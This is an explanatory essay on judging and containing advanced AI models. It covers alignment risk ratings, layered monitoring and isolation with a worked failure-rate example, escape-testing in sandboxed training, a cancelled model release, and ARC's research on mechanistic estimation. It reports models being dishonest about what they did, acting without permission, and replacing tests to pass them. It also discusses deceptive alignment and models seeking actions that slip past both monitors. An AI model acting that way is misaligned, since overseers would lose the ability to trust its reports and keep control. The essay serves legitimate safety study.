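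In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still cited a "very low" alignment risk for the company's most capable generally available model. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The company deserves credit for revising the rating, but the revision also suggests that Anthropic had earlier claimed more certainty than its evidence could support. The evidence behind the rating for Opus 5.5 makes catastrophic harm seem less likely than it would without any testing, but it doesn't establish that the model has no dangerous tendency.

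### What imperfect layers can still do

A developer can reduce the harm a model could do without proving that the model is harmless. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out two lines of defence. One is to train the model to be aligned, and the other is to use monitoring and access controls that limit the damage if that training fails.

Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A monitor alone would stop 80% of the attempts, and an isolated environment alone would stop 90%. If the two fail independently, 1 task in 500,000 ends in harm. If their failures overlap as much as possible, the monitor misses every attempt that escapes the isolated environment, and the rate rises to 1 in 100,000. That is five times the independent estimate but still a tenth of the rate with no protection. Correlated errors therefore weaken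 the claim that a system is safe much more than they weaken the reason for having several layers.

The calculation assumes that the model doesn't look for actions that will get past both layers. If a capable model did, the failure rates from ordinary tests could become irrelevant. Monitoring can also be too slow. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a possible problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That may be fast enough to stop a long attack, but not to prevent an agent from deleting data.

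OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, and cuts the models off from the live internet. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, so that staff can find gaps before a model in training does. The results of these tests are easier to interpret than a deception detector that flags nothing, because engineers can check whether a model reached the internet without knowing what it believed.

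Detecting a failure is also more informative than detecting none. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was not always honest about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The tests did not have to be complete to justify the decision, because once someone has confirmed a failure by reading what the model did, it doesn't matter how many others the tests would have missed.

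### Asking whether an output looks good for the right reasons

All these methods judge a model from samples of its behaviour or activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, describes the plan. Software would observe the structure that training adds to a network, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate.

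ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic. It has no exact definition of the word, but the central rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The post illustrates this with the question of whether more whole numbers below $2^{30}$ (about a billion) have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores $+1$ if its count of prime factors is even and $-1$ if the count is odd, and the task is to estimate the average score.

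Suppose that a sample of 1,000 numbers contains 520 even cases, scored $+1$ each, and 480 odd ones, scored $-1$ each, for a total of $+40$. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other billion numbers are like the sample, so it divides by 1,000 and gives an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two cases should be about equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore divides the same 40 by all $2^{30}$ numbers, which gives about 0.00000004. The sample changes the estimate only for the 1,000 numbers in it. If the argument is wrong, the estimate can be very bad, and ARC hopes that a better argument will then exist and can be added.

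ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling on average over networks with random weights. It has an algorithm that beats sampling for multi-layer perceptrons with random inputs drawn from a bell curve. Trained language models are far from random, and ARC doesn't yet know how to describe the structure that training creates. It wants to follow that structure as it forms during training, because the workings of a finished network could in principle be beyond any practical analysis. Realistic inputs, such as people's questions, are another obstacle. ARC is willing to learn about these from samples because, unlike the model's weights, they haven't been through a training process that could shape them to mislead the developer.

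Another idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would test whether an output looks good for the right reasons. Suppose a coding model usually passes its tests because its programs work, but on one task it passes because it has replaced the tests. The detector would flag the different mechanism behind the same score, even if nobody had thought to look for altered tests. In principle, the developer would not need a collection of confirmed lies, because they would compare each success with an explanation of the normal ones.

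If it worked, the method would deal with both cheating for reward and deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only to avoid correction. But the ARC researcher says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it, and that he can't explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic. For now, the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to explain why models do well on their training data.
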